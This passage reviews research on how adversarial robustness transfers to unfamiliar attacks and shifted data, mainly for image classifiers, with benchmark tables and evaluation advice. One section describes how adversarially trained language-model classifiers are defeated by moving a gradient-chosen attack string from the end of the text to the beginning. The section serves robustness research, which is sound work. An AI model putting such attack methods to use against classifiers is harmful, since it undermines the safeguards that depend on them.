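The largest comparison, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 robust models against six attacks they were not trained on, using images from the same source as the training data. The benchmark measures dataset shift separately. Two of the attacks use ℓp limits, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but with a larger budget or a different norm than in training. The other four are ReColor, which changes colours; StAdv, which distorts shapes; and PPGD and LPA, which limit how different the altered image looks, as measured by a neural network. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

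| Setting | Training budget | ℓp budgets in the test | Average loss of robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | ℓ∞ 12/255, ℓ2 0.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1 | 22 |

The test budgets for the ℓ2-trained models were much harder relative to training than those for the ℓ∞-trained models, so the 42-point loss doesn't show that ℓ2 training transfers worse. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives a total ℓ2 change of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 training budget. The losses are also averages over models and attacks, which can hide large differences between attacks. For a standard PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 49.4% under the training attack, but averaged 45.5% under the two other ℓp attacks and 19.1% under the four attacks without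 ℓp limits.

Robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to other ℓp attacks well, with a linear fit explaining more than 70% of the variation between models in every setting. The fit was poor for PPGD, LPA and StAdv, and for CIFAR-10 models trained with ℓ∞ attacks it explained almost none of the variation under LPA and StAdv. Robustness to ReColor, which changes an image's colours, did however rise with ℓp robustness. A developer who selects the model with the best robust accuracy under PGD will therefore usually get a good model for other ℓp norms too, but may gain no robustness to PPGD, LPA or StAdv.

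Li and colleagues extended the linear trend to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy under its training attack, which would average 52%, 35% and 52% robust accuracy under the six other attacks in the three settings. This is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in their ranking had 70.7% robust accuracy under the training attack and 35.8% under the unfamiliar ones. It also assumes that future methods will resemble existing ones.

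One existing method, from Pang and colleagues, departs from the trend. It combines adversarial training with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the lengths of the network's final features and weights so that only the angles between them matter. Their CIFAR-10 model ranked 70th against the training attack but third by average robustness under dataset shift and threat shift. The model from Rice and colleagues' study of robust overfitting is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture.

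| Model | Training attack | New data, same attack | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Rice and colleagues | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |

The two models are nearly identical except under unfamiliar attacks, where the Pang model is 18.4 points better. This is encouraging, but the Pang model's hypersphere embedding also changes the scale of the logits, which can weaken an attack without making the classifier more robust. An attack designed for this model would show how much of the 18.4-point difference comes from greater robustness.

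### Text classifiers and security detectors

Changing only where the attacker inserts a string can remove most of the benefit of adversarial training for text classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. They trained these classifiers against an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose a short string and adds it to the end of the text. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data.

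The reported metric is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered texts multiplied by one minus this rate. For example, a classifier with 98% accuracy on unaltered texts and an attack success rate of 5% has a robust accuracy of 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. Training against the end-of-text attack brought that attack's success rate below 5% for models of every size.

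Howe and colleagues then changed the attack in three ways.

| Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| A weaker attack, also at the end of the text | Robustness transferred well at every model size |
| The training attack, with the string 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| The training attack, with the string at the beginning | No model size transferred robustness effectively |

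The weaker attack works without the model's gradients, but it adds its string at the end of the text, as the training attack does, so it is a fairly easy test. Putting the string at the beginning defeats the training, even with the same search method. This may be because the classifiers partly learned to discount the end of the text. Howe and colleagues ran the beginning-of-text test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

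Robustness to weak attacks transferred much less well to strong ones. Training on random strings reduced the success rate of the stronger gradient-based attack against small models from above 95% to roughly 70–75%, and it helped larger models less.

Many alterations that fool a security detector would also break the file or network connection that carries the attack. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) built a platform for testing detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam under restrictions meant to prevent this. For network traffic, the platform lets an attack modify only the features that an attacker controls, recalculates the features that depend on them, and leaves the rest unchanged. For malware, an attack may add bytes at the end of a file or in unused gaps.

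The platform includes 15 attacks, 12 detectors and five datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that combining several models, or training on several attacks with standard methods, did not reliably protect detectors against an attacker who adjusts the mix of attacks to the detector. They propose weighting the attacks in training to maximise the share of records that the detector classifies correctly under every attack on a list. They report that detectors trained this way resist several attacks at once, including the adjusted mixes. Because this share depends on which attacks are listed, a high share is evidence of robustness to those attacks but little evidence of robustness to an attack of a different type.

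### Why union robustness is lower than the mean

Zhang and colleagues maximise a form of union robustness, which is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every attack in a stated set. Averaging robust accuracy across the attacks instead can hide serious weaknesses.

| Image | Small pixel changes | Rotation | Recolouring | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
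| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The mean robust accuracy is 75%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image succeeds on three of the four, so union robustness is 25%. If all three attacks had succeeded only on image 4, union robustness would be 75%. Union robustness is never higher than the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack, and never lower than 100% minus the sum of the classifier's failure rates under each attack. The developer has to save the result for each image under each attack to calculate it, because it can't be worked out from each attack's average alone.

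Mean robust accuracy and union robustness can differ greatly on real classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against rotations and shifts had a mean robust accuracy of 41.3% over the spatial and ℓ∞ attacks, but a union robustness of 0%. Someone who saw only the mean might think the network was moderately robust. The threat-shift scores in *OODRobustBench* are also means, taken over six attacks, so a model's union robustness over those attacks cannot exceed its score.

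Even union robustness covers only attackers who use one attack type at a time. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against two attack types, then tested them on attacks that combine both, using a fraction β of one type's budget and 1 − β of the other's. For example, with β = 1/2, the attacker might rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and add pixel changes of half the usual size.

| Dataset and attack types | Union robustness | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
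|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), ℓ∞ and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

For a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks provably never helps the attacker. The drop in score is a weighted average of the drops the two attacks cause at full strength, so the stronger attack alone does at least as well. Neural networks are roughly linear close to an input, which would explain why mixing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points in the last row. The argument doesn't apply to rotation, which doesn't add a fixed set of changes to the pixels, and mixed attacks that included rotation were much stronger.

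### Training against several attack types

One response is to train on more attack types. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training input with every type and tried two ways of using the results. They trained either on the altered version with the highest loss (the "max" strategy), to improve union robustness, or on all the versions (the "average" strategy), to improve mean robustness across the attack types.

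Both strategies worked better than training on a single type, at least on CIFAR-10. With ℓ∞ and spatial attacks, the max strategy reached a union robustness of 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network trained only against ℓ∞ changes. With ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, it reached 61.1%, compared with 53.1% for the better of the two single-type networks. It could have reached 66.2% if robustness to one type didn't interfere with robustness to the other, so the interference lowered the result by about 5 points. The networks classified all the altered training images correctly, which suggests that they relied partly on memorising them.

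On MNIST, a simpler dataset, the approach failed when Tramèr and Boneh combined ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The network appeared robust to gradient-based attacks of all three types but was right only about half the time once they added gradient-free attacks. The cause was a form of gradient masking:

1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, with a value of 0. The first layer of the network learned to ignore any pixel value below the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.
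2. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel above 0.3, so this is a real defence against ℓ∞ changes.
3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, and the network then responds to them.
4. Between 0 and 0.3, however, changing the pixel has no effect on the output. The gradient is zero, so PGD has no reason to start raising it.

The network could therefore achieve a low training loss without becoming robust, by making it harder for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks to find adversarial examples. A developer who tests new attack types using only gradient-based methods would miss this.

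Multi-attack training also takes a lot of computation, which rises in proportion to the number of attack types. In 2022, Croce and Hein proposed a method for norms that needs less computation because it trains only against the two extremes, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. If a classifier is linear near an input and resists both, it also resists any weighted mixture of them, including ℓ2 changes of moderate size. This gives some protection against a norm absent from training, but the argument doesn't extend to rotations or colour changes.

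### Training for attacks that nobody has specified

Two other methods are meant to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar attacks without specifying those attacks in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced one of them, perceptual adversarial training, in 2021. It limits how different an altered image looks from the original, rather than how much the pixels change. It measures this difference by feeding both images to a neural network and comparing the activations. This network can be the classifier being trained or a separate one, such as the older image classifier AlexNet. A slight rotation changes many pixels a lot but may change these activations only a little, so the limit can allow many types of alteration.

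Variation regularisation, proposed by Dai and colleagues in 2022, adds a penalty to training with an ordinary attack. For each input, it looks for the two allowed alterations whose features (the network's internal description of the image) are furthest apart, and penalises the distance between them. The variation is this largest distance averaged over inputs.

The justification is a bound on how much worse the classifier can do under a new attack. Write S for the alterations allowed in training, T for those allowed to the new attacker, and V(S) and V(T) for the variation under each. Suppose that the loss changes by at most K times the distance between features, and that both attackers may leave the input unaltered. Then

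loss under T − loss under S ≤ K · V(T).

This holds because the training attack does at least as much damage as leaving the input unaltered, and the new attack can't move the features more than V(T) away from those of the unaltered input. The developer doesn't know T and can't calculate V(T), so the method reduces V(S) instead. Reducing V(S) helps only if a small V(S) implies a small V(T).

The assumption is reasonable for some pairs of attacks. For a linear classifier, doubling the ℓ∞ budget doubles the variation. But in the problem with one strong feature, a classifier that uses only that feature has a variation of 0.08 under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and 4 under the ℓ1 budget of 2. This fiftyfold increase makes the bound nearly useless. Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies to the loss and doesn't directly give robust accuracy.

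Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using the same six attacks as before. The attacks in the ℓ∞ column use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | Two other ℓp attacks | Four attacks without ℓp limits | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, ℓ∞ | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Variation regularisation | 72.9% | 48.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
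| Perceptual, using AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Perceptual, using the classifier itself | 82.4% | 30.4% | 36.6% | 32.1% | 33.6% |
| Perceptual plus variation regularisation | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 47.8% |
| Several attack types, average strategy | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Several attack types, max strategy | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 30.0% |

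Variation regularisation raised the mean by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10.5, a poor trade-off for most uses. Perceptual training with AlexNet raised the mean by 15.4 points but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on unaltered images and by 20.8 under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack. Perceptual training with the classifier itself in place of AlexNet raised the mean by 5.7 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 1. Training on several attack types with the average strategy raised the mean by 2.6 points and gave better accuracy on unaltered images than standard training.

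These comparisons are not entirely fair. The perceptual and multi-attack networks have a larger architecture than the networks in the first two rows, which may account for some of their accuracy on unaltered images. More importantly, the networks had already trained on many of the "unfamiliar" attacks or on similar ones. The multi-attack networks trained on ReColor, StAdv, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so only PPGD and LPA were new types for them. Perceptual training uses the same kind of perceptual distance that PPGD and LPA limit, so its large gain is partly against its own attack type.

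Training against attacks in more norms didn't help in another test. A method that trains on several attacks and tries to equalise the classifier's performance across them had 78.0% accuracy on unaltered images and a mean accuracy of 26.1% under the six attacks. Standard PGD training did better on both.

### Leave-one-attack-out testing

A developer can avoid this overlap by planning the training and test attacks together. In leave-one-attack-out testing, the developer trains the classifier on every attack type in a collection except one, tests it on the omitted type, and repeats the process until each type has been left out once.

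1. List the attacks and put related ones into a single type.
2. For each type, train a classifier on the other types, using only the training records.
3. Attack the held-out records with the missing type at several budgets, using the strongest available attack of that type.
4. Train two reference classifiers, one with no adversarial training and one trained on the missing type.
5. Report the result for each type, and union robustness over all the types tested.

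The references make results for different attack types easier to compare. If, under the attack left out of training, the ordinary classifier has accuracy N, the classifier trained directly on that attack has accuracy D, and the classifier trained on the other types has accuracy H, then the share of robustness that transferred is (H − N)/(D − N). The CIFAR-10 results of Tramèr and Boneh can serve as an example because they involve only two types, so leaving one out means training on the other.

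| Missing type | Trained on | N | H | D | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0.0% | 53.4% | 71.0% | 75% |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 18.8% | 66.2% | 28% |
| Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ | 5.9% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 4% |
| ℓ∞ | Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0% |

The main fault of many such tests is that the attack left out of training closely resembles the ones included. The published test of Meta Invariance Defense used FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, which all follow the gradient of the loss. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM adds momentum to BIM, so that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Whichever attack is left out, training still includes three similar ones.

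The two-input classifier from the beginning shows how little such a test can add. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD moved its input to (0.7, 0.8), and the other three attacks end at the same point because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. A developer who trained on three of these attacks and tested on the fourth would be testing on an altered input already used in training. In a neural network, the four attacks produce different altered inputs, but all stay within the same threat model.

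The developer can check whether the threat model used in training would have allowed the altered records from the attack left out of training. If it would have allowed nearly all of them, the test measures resistance to another search method of the same type. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence about a new attack type. Passing the check doesn't prove that an attack is different enough, because even records just outside the old budget count as new. For example, raising an ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 9/255 would pass the check but teach the developer very little.

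Attacks should be grouped by what they alter. PPGD and LPA should be left out of training together because both limit perceptual distance. For text, experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks that add a string at the end and attacks that add one at the beginning belong in separate types, even when the same search produces the strings. For a malware detector, adding bytes to a file and changing existing instructions could be separate types.

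A weak attack of a type left out of training can also make robustness appear to transfer better than it does. Tramèr and Boneh found that the direct ℓ1 version of PGD is very inefficient because each step changes only one number in the input. Their replacement changes many of the numbers with the largest gradients at once. Someone testing with the original version might have concluded that robustness transferred to ℓ1 changes, when the attack had failed only because it needed more steps.

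The budgets need to be chosen with similar care, and Kang and colleagues recommend a range for each attack type. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should classify attacked images about as accurately as an ordinary network classifies unaltered ones. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy even of a network trained against it or alter images enough to confuse people. Kang and colleagues show that deliberately mismatched ranges make some attack types look stronger than they are.

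Combining the test with cross-validation multiplies the compute required. Five attack types and five folds require 25 runs of adversarial training, not counting the reference classifiers, and each run has to generate four types of attack. If each attack takes about the same compute, that is 100 units of attack generation, compared with 5 for five-fold cross-validation with a single attack. If that is too much, a developer can use one fixed split of the data and keep all the attack types. In either case, the developer has to choose the model and its settings without using the held-out attack type, because an attack that has influenced those choices no longer tests robustness to something new.

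## Measuring robust accuracy on new data

To measure how dataset shift affects robustness, a developer changes only the test data, keeping the trained classifier and the attack used to train it. The new records must have the same classes as the old ones. The developer reruns the attack on every new record with the same perturbation budget, then compares the robust accuracy with that on the original test set.

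The comparison requires accuracy on unaltered records and robust accuracy, each measured on both the old and the new data. Suppose that on the old data, accuracy on unaltered records is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%, so the classifier withstands the attack on two thirds of the records it gets right. On the new data, robust accuracy is 40%. If accuracy on unaltered records has fallen to 60%, the classifier has become worse at the task but still withstands the attack on two thirds of the records it gets right. If accuracy on unaltered records is still 90%, that share has fallen to 44%, and the attack has become more effective. Robust accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it falls from 60% to 40% in both.

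### How the largest benchmark works

Li and colleagues made this comparison in a paper first released in 2023 and last updated in 2024. It covers the 706 models in their benchmark, which is also the source of many of the results on unfamiliar attacks above. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench or other published work and trained the rest themselves. All but 15 of the 706 use the same three settings and training budgets as before: 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes.

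The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Eight are natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They consist of images that other researchers collected separately for the same classes. CIFAR-10.1, for example, contains new photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals, while CIFAR-10-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The remaining 15 are corruptions, which a program applies to the original test images. They include noise, blur, fog and changes in contrast, each at five levels of severity. The attacker starts from the corrupted image, and the corruption doesn't use up any of the attacker's budget.

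Li and colleagues therefore evaluated each model on 79 shifted test sets (4 + 15 × 5), on the original test set, and against six unfamiliar attacks on the original images. That makes 86 evaluations per model and about 60,700 in total. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. They compared the two attacks on the original test data, using all the public RobustBench models in the three settings. The results generally differed by less than half a point. For the two exceptions, they switched to a stronger version of the attack.

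A model's score for dataset shift is the mean of two averages, one over the four natural shifts and one over all the corruptions. Each natural shift therefore counts for one eighth of the score and each type of corruption for one thirtieth. A developer whose classifier will process many foggy photos and no paintings would need different weights.

### How much robust accuracy fell

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 changes, and 27 points for the ImageNet models. The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24, but those figures also include the unfamiliar attacks. The most robust model in each setting lost more than the average. The last column below is robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

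| Setting | Unaltered images, old and new data | Robust accuracy, old and new data | Share of correct answers that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.2%, 76.0% | 70.7%, 44.4% | 76%, 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5%, 80.0% | 85.0%, 60.8% | 89%, 76% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.9%, 45.8% | 59.8%, 23.6% | 76%, 51% |

(The first version gives the robust accuracies in the top row to two decimals, which round to 70.8% and 44.5%. The latest version cuts off the second decimal.)

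All three models had both problems from the invented example. They made more mistakes on unaltered images, and an attacker could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones.

Some shifts reduced robust accuracy much more than the average shift did. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the average loss was 38 points on CIFAR-10-R, 32 with altered contrast and 30 with fog.

Methods that protect against corruptions without adversarial training gave almost no robustness to attacks. CARD-Deck, the top method on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions, correctly classified 83.5% of unattacked images from the shifted datasets, more than any model in the table. Its robust accuracy on the same datasets was only 0.5%, so high accuracy on unattacked shifted images is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

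### Predicting robust accuracy from the original test set

A model's robust accuracy on the original data predicts its robust accuracy on the new data surprisingly well. For most shifts, a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation between models. Writing r for robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, in per cent, the lines for models trained against ℓ∞ changes are

natural shifts: 0.64 × r − 6.30

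corruptions: 0.79 × r − 4.16

For a model with 60% robust accuracy, the first line gives 0.64 × 60 − 6.30 = 32.1% and the second gives 0.79 × 60 − 4.16 = 43.2%.

| Original test set | Natural shifts | Corruptions | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3% | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 60% | 32.1% | 43.2% | 37.7% |
| 100% | 57.7% | 74.8% | 66.3% |

A model that scores ten points higher on the original test set scores about seven points higher on the new data. More robust models therefore do better on new data but also lose more points when the data change. In the paper's main table, the best CIFAR-10 model lost 26 points and the worst lost 18.

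The last row shows the result of extending the lines to a perfect model, as Li and colleagues did for unfamiliar attacks. This again assumes that future methods will resemble existing ones. In the other two settings, their ceilings for new data are 71% for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes and 43% for ImageNet models. They conclude that present methods are unlikely to give high robustness on new data, even if those methods do very well on the original test set.

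Earlier researchers had found a similar linear relation for ordinary accuracy. According to the FAQ on the OODRobustBench website, researchers could not assume that it also held for robust accuracy, because improving either kind of accuracy often lowers the other. Croce and colleagues had also studied how robust models perform on shifted data. According to the FAQ, their analysis was much smaller than OODRobustBench's and showed a linear trend for three CIFAR-10 shifts and 39 models.

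Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor substitute for robust accuracy when predicting robust accuracy on new data. It explains only about 12% of the variation on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, though about 75% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is low partly because many of the models that Li and colleagues trained themselves were accurate but not robust.

The coefficients above apply only to CIFAR-10 models and these shifts. On ImageNet, the slope for fog is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images add only about one point on foggy images. A developer working on malware or loan records would have to fit a new line, which requires several adversarially trained models and labelled data from the new source.

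A developer may be able to estimate robust accuracy on new data without labels. For ordinary accuracy, researchers can estimate the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data from how often pairs of models give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues found that agreement on attacked images is also linear. The line explained 99% of the variation for CIFAR-10.1 and 95% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. This suggests that the method would also work for robust accuracy. However, attacks such as PGD use the correct label to compute the loss, so without labels the developer would have to attack the classifier's own prediction instead.

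### Where the prediction fails

A model trained with HAT, a variant of adversarial training by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, had 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images but about 15% under Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel. This was a drop of 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. The HAT model also lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with averages of 12 and 8.

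Its overall score gives little sign of this. The two lines predict a mean of 38.3% for this model on shifted data, and it scored 35.1%, which is 3.2 points lower. Its extra losses on the three kinds of noise add up to 37 + 31 + 30 = 98 points. Each kind counts for one thirtieth of the score, so together they lower it by 3.3 points, which accounts for the whole shortfall. Someone who read only the average wouldn't know that noise from a grainy camera could remove most of the model's robustness.

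HAT is probably not the cause. RobustBench has four implementations of it, and Li and colleagues saw the collapse in only one. They also saw it consistently in models from one published training recipe and in models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two data-augmentation methods that alter the training images in varied ways. They suspect that the two methods share some image operation that causes the problem, but they haven't identified it.

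The prediction is also less reliable for good models than for mediocre ones. Across the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, the line for Gaussian noise explains 86% of the variation, but it explains only 32% among models whose accuracy and robust accuracy add up to at least 140. For the overall dataset-shift score, the figure falls only from 99% to 94%. The better models come mostly from published work and were trained with more varied methods, which may be why they depart from the line more often. A developer choosing between two of the best models should test both on the shifts that matter rather than rely on the line.

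### Natural shifts and severity

Corruptions take much less work to produce than new photographs, since a program can apply them to images that already have labels. But for a model at 60%, the lines above predict 11 points less robust accuracy on natural shifts than on corruptions, so a test with corruptions alone would probably be too optimistic. In a large 2020 comparison of ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues similarly found that robustness to synthetic changes usually gave little or no robustness to natural ones, though their result mainly concerns ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under attack.

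The severity of a shift can also change which model is best. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage under one shift may disappear when the same shift gets slightly stronger. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests this by increasing each shift in finer steps. As images became more like paintings, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) went from better than the other models to worse. For a cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but most failures under the cartoon style occurred at about the same strength.

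Both studies measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show that rankings by robust accuracy change in the same way. They are still a good reason to report robust accuracy separately for each severity. This requires no extra evaluations, because the developer already has to run them to compute the average.

### Which training methods do better than the line

A training method can improve robust accuracy on new data by moving a model further along the line or by lifting it above the line. Li and colleagues measure the second effect with adversarial effective robustness, which is a model's measured robust accuracy on new data minus the value the line predicts. They adapted it from a measure that Taori and colleagues had used for ordinary accuracy.

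For example, a model trained with variation regularisation, which penalises changes in a network's features, had 48.9% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The mean of the two lines predicts 29.7% on the new data and the model got 31.4%, so its adversarial effective robustness is 1.7 points. A standard PGD-trained network with the same architecture had slightly higher robust accuracy on the original data (49.4%) but slightly lower on the new data (30.2%).

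A model can have a high value without being robust. A network trained only against colour changes scored 2.6 points, the highest in that comparison, but its robust accuracy on new data was 3.4%, which was still more than the line had predicted.

Most methods moved models along the line relating robust accuracy on the original test set to robust accuracy on new data. For example, adding synthetic images to the training data of one large CIFAR-10 network raised its robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original test set and from 35.9% to 42.8% on new data. Both gains are useful, but the gain on new data is about what the line predicts from the gain on the original test set. Adding real images gave almost the same result.

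Architecture made more difference on ImageNet. A vision transformer and an older convolutional network, ResNet-152, had similar robust accuracy on the original images (45.9% and 43.6%), but on the new data the transformer had 18.0% and ResNet-152 had 14.1%. Even so, the transformer was only 1.5 points above the line, and ResNet-152 was 1.3 points below it.

Li and colleagues also tested one attempt to combine adversarial training with REx, a technique for generalising to new data that tries to equalise a model's performance across several training environments. In this attempt, each type of attack was treated as an environment. Robust accuracy on new data was 26.2%, four points lower than with standard PGD training. Li and colleagues suggest using different groups of data as the environments instead, which would be closer to the technique's purpose.

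### Training on several domains and testing on another

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached the more favourable conclusion that robustness generalises to unseen domains. They ran leave-one-source-out tests under attack, using domains (groups of images that differ in style or origin) as the sources.

The main experiments used four collections of images. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. TerraIncognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different locations. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in different styles, and VLCS contains everyday objects from different photo collections. Alhamoud and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on an equal mixture of ordinary and PGD-altered images,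 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They selected models using only the training domains and repeated each experiment four times. The robust accuracies below were measured against AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, unseen domain | PGD training, training domains | PGD training, unseen domain | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 0.0% | 52.3% | 34.0% | 65% |
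| VLCS | 0.0% | 58.8% | 47.1% | 80% |
| TerraIncognita | 0.0% | 52.9% | 4.0% | 7% |

On the first three datasets, adversarial training still gave a lot of robustness on images from an unseen domain, while ordinary training gave almost none. Most of the drop in robust accuracy on these datasets came from mistakes on unaltered images. On PACS, for example, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.8% to 75.3%, while the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell only from 82% to 75%.

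TerraIncognita is a serious exception. PGD training raised robust accuracy at the unseen location from 0% to only 4.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images there from 44.1% to 27.5%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the unseen domain in the other three datasets, by about 5 to 7 points.

In four of the 16 comparisons for adversarially trained models, AutoAttack left slightly higher accuracy than PGD, by up to 0.9 points. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD, so it should not do worse on the same images. Differences of about a point between these figures may therefore come from how the researchers ran the tests rather than from real differences in robustness.

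Alhamoud and colleagues also studied certified robustness, which comes with a proof that no alteration within a given limit changes the label. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the classifier gives most often. If that label is far enough ahead of the others, a theorem guarantees that small alterations can't change the result. An extension covers deformations such as rotation, shifting and scaling. Alhamoud and colleagues report that these guarantees also carried over to unseen domains, for both pixel changes and five kinds of deformation.

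They found the same in a medical application with a real shift between training and test data. Training on adversarial examples greatly improved robustness in the unseen setting and had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. This test is closer to real deployment than sketches and cartoons are, but it covers only one application.

The amount of robustness that carried over was not closely related to how similar the domains looked. Alhamoud and colleagues measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images using the features a neural network extracts from them. A developer therefore can't assume that robustness will carry over just because the new images resemble the old ones, and has to run the attack on the new images.

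### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' measurements are compatible, even though one reports that robustness generalises and the other that it degrades severely, because they use different baselines. Alhamoud and colleagues mainly test whether adversarial training still helps on new data, so they compare it with ordinary training. Li and colleagues compare each model with its own result on the original test set to measure how much of its robust accuracy remains on new data.

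On PACS, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the unseen domain from 0.3% to 56.7%, which is a reason to use it. But robust accuracy was still 19 points lower there than on the training domains, so a reported 76% may not be safe to rely on for new data. The best CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark kept 63% of its robust accuracy on new data, close to the 65% for OfficeHome.

Both studies also found that models with higher robust accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher robust accuracy on new data. Alhamoud and colleagues compared PGD training with TRADES and found that models trained with TRADES were more robust on both the training domains and the unseen domain in all four datasets.

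These studies don't show whether training on several domains preserves more robustness than training on one, as in the benchmark's models, because they used different images, networks and attack budgets. A direct test would hold all of those constant and change only the number of training domains.

### Why new data can reduce robustness

New data can make the same attack budget more damaging. Suppose a classifier tells two classes apart by the brightness of one patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch is 0.45 in one class and 0.55 in the other, and the decision boundary is at 0.50. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can't move an image from either class across the boundary, so robust accuracy is 100%.

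Now suppose fog halves the contrast, which changes the values to 0.475 and 0.525. The classifier still labels every unaltered image correctly. But each class is only 0.025 from the boundary, so the attacker can always cross it and robust accuracy is 0%. Retraining on foggy images wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can change the patch to 0.50 in both classes, making the classes identical. If the classes are equally common, no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy.

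Ding and colleagues described this kind of effect in 2019. They changed the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without changing what the images showed, then trained and tested each network on a single version of the data. Ordinarily trained networks were about equally accurate on every version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks differed significantly between versions. The effect may help explain why fog and altered contrast were among the most damaging shifts in the benchmark, although those corruptions also reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

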